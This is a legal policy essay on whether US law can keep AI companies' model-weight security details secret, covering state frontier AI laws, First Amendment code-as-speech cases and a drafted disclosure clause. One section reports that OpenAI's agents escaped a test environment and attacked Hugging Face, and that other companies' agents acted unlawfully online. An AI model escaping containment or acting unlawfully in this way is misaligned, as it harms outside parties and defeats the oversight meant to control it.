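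The closest thing to a court test of the frontier AI laws was a lawsuit by xAI and the Justice Department over Colorado's 2024 act, which covered different subjects. The state replaced that act with a milder law on May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act don't seem to have faced a comparable lawsuit yet. The compelled-speech dispute between xAI and California is about a separate law on training data.

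Political pressure has worked faster than litigation. In February the White House wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, that would have required large developers to publish safety plans (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia has since won a Senate seat and told Keith's panel that he will reintroduce the bill. In June he and 202 other state lawmakers opposed a U.S. House draft that would have frozen state AI laws for three years. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described the draft as bipartisan.

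### What the public learned about the Hugging Face attack

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models, reported that an unknown party was attacking it. Within a week, OpenAI admitted that its own AI agents had carried out the attack after escaping a test environment, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026).

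Kwame Raoul, the state's attorney general, blamed the way AI companies train such agents. He argued that rewarding a model for achieving a goal and penalizing it for failing leads it to take reckless measures.

OpenAI admitted a security failure, and the public learned that the barriers around the agents had not held and which company had been running them. Under a rule like the one for SGI, OpenAI would have had to check whether its account revealed an uncorrected weakness, and anyone else who published such a weakness without authorization could have faced a penalty. The first account would have come from the regulator, which might have released parts of the story after the repairs, as the NRC sometimes does for nuclear plants.

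California's law probably did little to bring the facts out. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or injury, and the agents' conduct caused none that was reported. A third requires catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could disagree about whether the agents' conduct fits that definition. If OpenAI did file a report, the public records exemption would keep it secret.

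So the public depended on the companies' willingness to talk. Hugging Face had been attacked and had its own reasons to warn users. After it did, OpenAI could hardly stay silent for long, although it could still decide how much to publish. SB 53 gave readers one safeguard by barring large developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. But a company can leave out a good deal without misleading anyone, and an attack that stayed inside OpenAI's own systems might never have become public.

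In September, Raoul and 25 other attorneys general asked Congress for a firmer approach, in which the government would investigate incidents and publish its findings. They noted that Anthropic and Meta had also acknowledged, after the Hugging Face attack, that their agents had acted unlawfully on the open internet. But two months earlier, the Illinois act had exempted developers' incident reports from the Freedom of Information Act in Raoul's own state.

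## Could an AI security law use the same secrecy rules without violating the First Amendment?

Congress could almost certainly order officials to keep AI companies' security plans confidential. It could probably also forbid the companies and their staff from revealing a short list of details. A ban that also covered reporters and outside researchers would probably violate the First Amendment. These are predictions, because no such ban on AI companies exists for a court to rule on.

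### Where the nuclear comparison works

Guarding model weights is a lot like guarding a reactor. Both require controlling who enters a room or logs in to a system, watching for intruders and stopping them, and in both cases a detailed account of those arrangements would help a thief. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, describe weights as valuable assets open to theft or misuse. A single theft may be impossible to undo, because police can recover a stolen cylinder of chlorine but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a file.

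Keeping security measures secret would not address the danger from a model's outputs. Just Security, a national security law journal, points out that these outputs are a security problem even if access to the model's weights is restricted. The government could answer that someone who steals the weights can remove the model's safeguards more easily than a paying customer can.

### Where it doesn't

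A nuclear security plan is almost entirely about guards, alarms and barriers, while the frameworks that state laws require of AI companies deal mostly with what a model could do and how the company would respond. Voters, journalists and the companies argue about these things. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. A law that made test results secret would leave that debate without this evidence.

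Bartholdi (2026), writing for TechFreedom, a think tank skeptical of regulation, argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that a company's choices of training data, alignment objectives and guardrails are editorial decisions. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court discussed how social media companies select posts for their feeds. The Court didn't rule on training AI models, so the argument is untested. But even a judge who rejected it could recognize that explaining a guardrail is closer to public debate than revealing a door code is.

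Some test results may already be secret under the Atomic Energy Act. According to *AI "Born Secret"?*, from Princeton's CITP, the Act's rules on weapons information become more likely to apply as models approach the abilities of a physics undergraduate. Those rules would cover a few answers about bomb design, but they don't justify hiding test results in general.

AI developers also have no equivalent of a reactor license. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary program in which agencies can examine a new model for up to 30 days, and under its terms the program authorizes no mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models. According to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026), Anthropic suspended them for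 everyone because it is hard to tell who is a foreign national. The government can therefore stop an AI product without a licensing system, but it lacks the long supervisory relationship that makes a nuclear company's silence easier to justify.

### When code is speech

A plain-English description of a lock is speech. But some security details exist only as computer code, such as a file listing which employees may copy an AI model's weights, and courts have disagreed about when code counts as speech.

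The early cases were about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the State Department refused him the license that export rules required. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, reasoning that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government let him publish before the rehearing took place, so the ruling is not binding precedent.

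In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit went further and treated all source code as protected, but left the lower court to decide whether the export rules survived intermediate scrutiny. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit applied the same test and upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

The Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) made it harder to claim First Amendment protection for computer code. Defense Distributed publishes files for making guns on 3D printers, and New Jersey had made it a crime to send such files to people in the state who aren't licensed gun makers. The court held that the First Amendment doesn't cover code used only to make a machine do something. Anyone claiming protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates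 ideas, and a court should consider who sends it, who receives it and for what purpose. The company lost because its complaint hardly explained what its files did, and it had turned down a chance to add the facts.

Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code is covered without such extra proof. New Jersey first chose not to respond, but the Court asked it to, and the state filed its opposition on November 25 (Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). The Court's request suggests that at least one justice was interested, but the Court refuses most petitions.

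Model weights are even less readable than the gun files. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argued that weights are instructions to a machine, because even a skilled engineer can't learn what they mean by reading billions of numbers. He borrowed fellow law professor Orin Kerr's example of a padlock, which isn't speech even if handing it to someone is the best way to explain how it works.

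Rozenshtein was answering a joint comment to the Commerce Department led by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group. The comment warned that export controls on publishing model weights might unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue. In its own comments, CDT (2024) wrote that the government may have to tailor its policies on openly released models to the First Amendment.

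Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, agree with Rozenshtein about weights but think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss with one another. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors strict limits on advanced AI, so this concession is somewhat more credible. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, presents the work as a starting point. Mark and Scher misread *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code, the version of a program that machines run, when the panel expressed no opinion on it. Rozenshtein also slightly overstates his case when he writes that later courts had avoided protecting object code. According to the Third Circuit, the *Corley* court presumed that object code is protected when one programmer sends it to another.

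If these writers are right about weights, the government could more easily use a secrecy law to stop an engineer from giving the weights away than to stop her from describing the room that holds them. Its lawyers might respond with another passage from the Third Circuit, which approved of rulings that flight charts fall outside the First Amendment even though they convey information. They could argue that a network diagram is the same kind of tool. That argument seems weak, because a pilot uses a chart to steer, while a regulator reads a diagram to judge whether the network is safe.

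### Four ways to impose silence

| Who must stay silent | Likely test | Probable outcome (a judgment) |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who hold the plans | None for refusing the public; a lenient one for limits on staff | Upheld |
| Companies that accept secrecy in exchange for a contract or classified help | Reasonableness, if the secrecy stays within the deal | Upheld within the deal, struck down beyond it |
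| A developer and its staff | Strict scrutiny, or a slightly milder version | A narrow federal ban survives, though not by much; a broad one fails |
| Everyone | Strict scrutiny, and the Pentagon Papers standard for an injunction | Struck down for reporters and researchers |

### Confidential files

A statute could require a developer to write a security plan and send it to an agency, exempt the plan from FOIA, and forbid officials to release it, while leaving the developer free to post it online. The public would have no First Amendment claim, because nobody has a constitutional right to government files. A company that objected would have to challenge the requirement to write the plan, and courts would probably uphold a requirement to describe guards and locks.

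The objection to this approach is about policy. If the regulator accepts a bad plan, nobody outside the regulator and the company will know. A rule that protected everything in the file would also keep test results secret unless the company published them.

Secrecy is also hard to take back once the law has allowed it. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) cites a 2002 decision against a law that would have let a state publish cigarette ingredients. Nobody had promised the tobacco companies secrecy, but the court found that they could reasonably expect it because the law had traditionally let them keep their recipes secret. Hattingh, a former fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, worries that AI companies will gain the same expectation from state laws that let them redact trade secrets without anyone checking.

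He is one of the sharper critics of secrecy in AI law, and he proposes that a company can't withhold a trade secret if the public needs it to understand a catastrophic risk. But he would still let companies withhold details, such as a guard schedule, to protect public safety or national security. Congress could follow him by promising secrecy only for details that would help a thief and warning companies from the start that it may publish the rest.

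### Secrecy as part of a deal

If the National Security Agency (NSA) showed a developer classified evidence of how foreign spies broke into other companies, and the developer signed a promise not to disclose it, the government would almost certainly win a suit to enforce that promise. It would have roughly the same case it had against Frank Snepp, the former CIA officer. A military contract could also require the developer not to discuss the computers that run the Pentagon's copy of a model.

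The developer can answer that an agreement with the government covers only the subject of that agreement. It wrote its own guard schedule before the NSA contacted it, and it may have other models that no agency uses. In a case about AIDS funding, the Supreme Court distinguished between conditions on speech inside a government program and conditions on speech outside it. That distinction supports the company, and a clause that stopped it from criticizing the Pentagon would be unconstitutional.

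Contracts also give officials a way to punish companies. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, according to CNA. EFF, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, argued in a court brief that the Pentagon had acted to punish an uncooperative company and had no legitimate security concern. If a court agreed, lawful contract wording wouldn't be a defense for the government.

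The developer must also be free to refuse. In November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the NSA access to certain models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. Release would generally depend on following the NSA's recommendations. A developer that signed a secrecy agreement to get through that review would have little choice, so a court should treat the agreement as a ban on disclosure.

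### A ban on the developer and its staff

Congress could also base a ban on section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act and forbid a developer and its staff to reveal specific details about how they protect model weights. The ban would restrict speech based on its content, so courts would probably apply strict scrutiny.

The government would emphasize that theft is hard to undo and that the ban would cover a narrow subject. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) listed 38 kinds of attack and recommended five levels of protection, all in general terms, so a ban on disclosing one company's security details would leave plenty to discuss. The government would also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which Mark and Scher discuss. The Supreme Court let Congress forbid a group to teach peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist organizations, without proof that an attack was imminent.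 But the teachers in *Holder* meant to work directly with those organizations, whereas an engineer who speaks at a conference isn't working with a thief.

The company would argue that the government doesn't need the ban. California, New York and Illinois regulate the same developers without one, and the Supreme Court has counted such comparisons against secrecy rules before. Companies also have their own reasons to keep their defenses secret, and they can enforce confidentiality agreements. The ban would therefore matter mainly when a company wants to answer a critic or an employee wants to expose a failure, and judges protect speech most strongly in those situations.

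Still, a narrow federal ban would probably survive, because few people need to publish a network diagram to make an argument. It would have a better chance if the Court adopted the milder test that Justice Kagan suggested in *Chiles*. Its chances would also depend on evidence of danger. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence of danger, but it didn't involve stolen weights.

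### A ban on everyone

A law could instead copy the SGI rule's reach and bind anyone who acquires the protected details. A leaked network map helps a thief no matter who publishes it, as the law's supporters would say, but most leaked secrets also do harm whoever publishes them, including those that the Supreme Court has let newspapers print.

Mark and Scher reached a similar conclusion about the broader idea of classifying AI research. They think it is sound policy, but that enforcing it would be a classic prior restraint and would have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard. Suppressing a leaked network diagram would rarely meet that standard, because a company can reconfigure its network much as a plant can change its patrols. Mark and Scher also note that officials often avoid prosecuting leaks because a public trial could reveal more secrets.

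Independent security researchers would probably suffer most, because their work is finding weaknesses that companies have missed. A much narrower ban could survive a First Amendment challenge, such as a ban on giving a security plan to someone the speaker knows is planning a theft, but laws on theft and trade secrets already cover much of that.

### Congress or a state

The First Amendment limits states as much as Congress, but judges give some deference to federal officials who testify about spies and foreign governments, and a state attorney general has no intelligence agency to provide that testimony. A state would instead have to rely on its interest in preventing theft and protecting the public.

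A state ban would also be awkward to apply. New Jersey's gun-file law covers files sent to people in New Jersey, but people in every state can read an engineer's online description of a network. California requires large developers to publish how they approach securing their model weights, so a developer bound by another state's ban would have to rely on California's redaction clause to obey both laws.

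Congress could avoid most of this because it can override state law, but it would have to act itself. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency could build an AI research secrecy system without new legislation, and the same is surely true of a ban on disclosing security details. The dispute over the Commerce Department's June directive shows the risk of stretching an old statute. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argued that neither the export statute nor its regulations establish that access to a model counts as an export.

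A federal ban on disclosure would also have to fit around duties to publish. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have replaced the three states' frontier rules with its own publication duties, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If a later version added a ban, a developer could break the law by including a sentence or by leaving it out, depending on whether an official thought it had to be kept secret or published. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has warned that rules requiring AI companies to publish can also face First Amendment scrutiny, so such a law might have to survive challenges to both its ban and its publication duties.

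### Drafting a clause

A legislator in a hurry might write this:

> No frontier developer, and no employee or contractor of one, may disclose information about the security of its model weights.

The biggest problem with the sentence is the word "information", which is broad enough to include general criticism such as "our security is terrible". Section 147 avoids this problem by applying only to details about a specific plant, and the clause should name the kinds of detail it covers. New Jersey's statute survived a vagueness challenge largely because it described a type of file and what the file had to be able to do, and a jury can decide as a question of fact whether a file fits that description.

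The word "security" is nearly as bad, because AI companies also use it for the barriers that keep a model from escaping a test, and the public had good reason to hear about those after the Hugging Face attack. The clause should mention theft. "Model weights" should become "unreleased model weights", because published weights no longer need guarding.

The phrase "employee or contractor" would cover a cleaner who notices a guard asleep. The Supreme Court protected the Florida reporter's own knowledge from the grand jury rule, so the clause should bind people only for what they received in confidence. It should also say "knowingly disclose," or an engineer could face a penalty for accidentally leaving a diagram on a train. "Frontier developer" includes small companies that the state laws exempt from writing about security. Limiting the ban to large developers would leave some dangerous model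 weights uncovered, but the ban is a poor fit for companies that never had to write a security plan.

With the other safeguards added, the clause gets longer:

> (a) A large frontier developer, and anyone who received protected details in confidence through work for it, may not knowingly disclose them to outsiders.
>
> (b) Protected details are current, unpublished details about the guards, locks, access controls or network layout that protect unreleased model weights. They are protected only if the agency has found in writing, for that developer, that disclosure would significantly increase the likelihood of theft.
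>
> (c) The following are never protected: the fact of a theft or attempted theft, a violation of law or of a published promise, test results, model behavior, company policy, opinions, and facts from public sources.
>
> (d) Anyone may report protected details to Congress, a regulator or the police, or discuss them with a lawyer. A researcher may describe a weakness 90 days after reporting it to the developer.
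>
> (e) On request, the agency must say within 10 days which passages of a text are protected. If the speaker objects, the agency has 30 days to ask a court to forbid publication of those passages, and must prove the harm. If the agency misses either deadline, the speaker may publish.
>
> (f) A finding expires after two years unless the agency renews it on current evidence.

The finding in (b) is stricter than the NRC's blanket finding. Few companies qualify as large developers, so an agency could look at each one's arrangements without much trouble. The meaning of "significantly" is still open to argument, but staff can learn in advance from a written finding what they can't say, and a judge can read it.

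The list in (c) must override (b) when the two conflict. Suppose a developer's published framework promises that two guards will always watch the storage room, and an employee reveals that one of them left in March and nobody replaced him. That information is useful to a thief, but it also reveals a broken promise, and the company can end the danger by hiring a guard. Officials would dislike this result, but without it the clause would keep negligence secret. "Facts from public sources" has a precedent in the export rules, which exempt widely distributed software.

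Under (d) an employee can take the details to officials, but not to a newspaper. At Peach Bottom, the written complaint about sleeping guards brought no results until a television station had the video. An employee whose report goes unanswered could still use (c) to tell a reporter that the company broke its promise, as long as she leaves out details about the locks and the network. The 90 days roughly match the time many security researchers already give companies to make repairs. The exception is for auditors and researchers to whom the company has given access. An outsider who finds a weakness unaided doesn't need it, because (a) never applied to her.

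The deadlines in (e) come from Judge Newman's solution for FBI gag orders. The agency would also have to name the passages it objects to, which the NRC at first refused to do for POGO. Officials might object that a busy judge could take months, so the clause could let the court extend a short temporary order once, but an order that renews itself would bring back the problem. AI companies may not object to court review, since Anthropic has shown lawmakers a draft bill that would require it for a much bigger step than blocking a paragraph. Under that bill, CNA reported, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington before halting a dangerous model.

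The two-year period in (f) is arbitrary, but it is long enough to cover most arrangements and short enough that someone has to review the secrecy again. The word "current" in (b) ends protection for an abandoned guard schedule sooner. The law should also say that if it expires, the ban on disclosure by companies and their staff ends the same day, but officials must still withhold the files they hold. This would prevent the kind of confusion that followed the end of CFATS.
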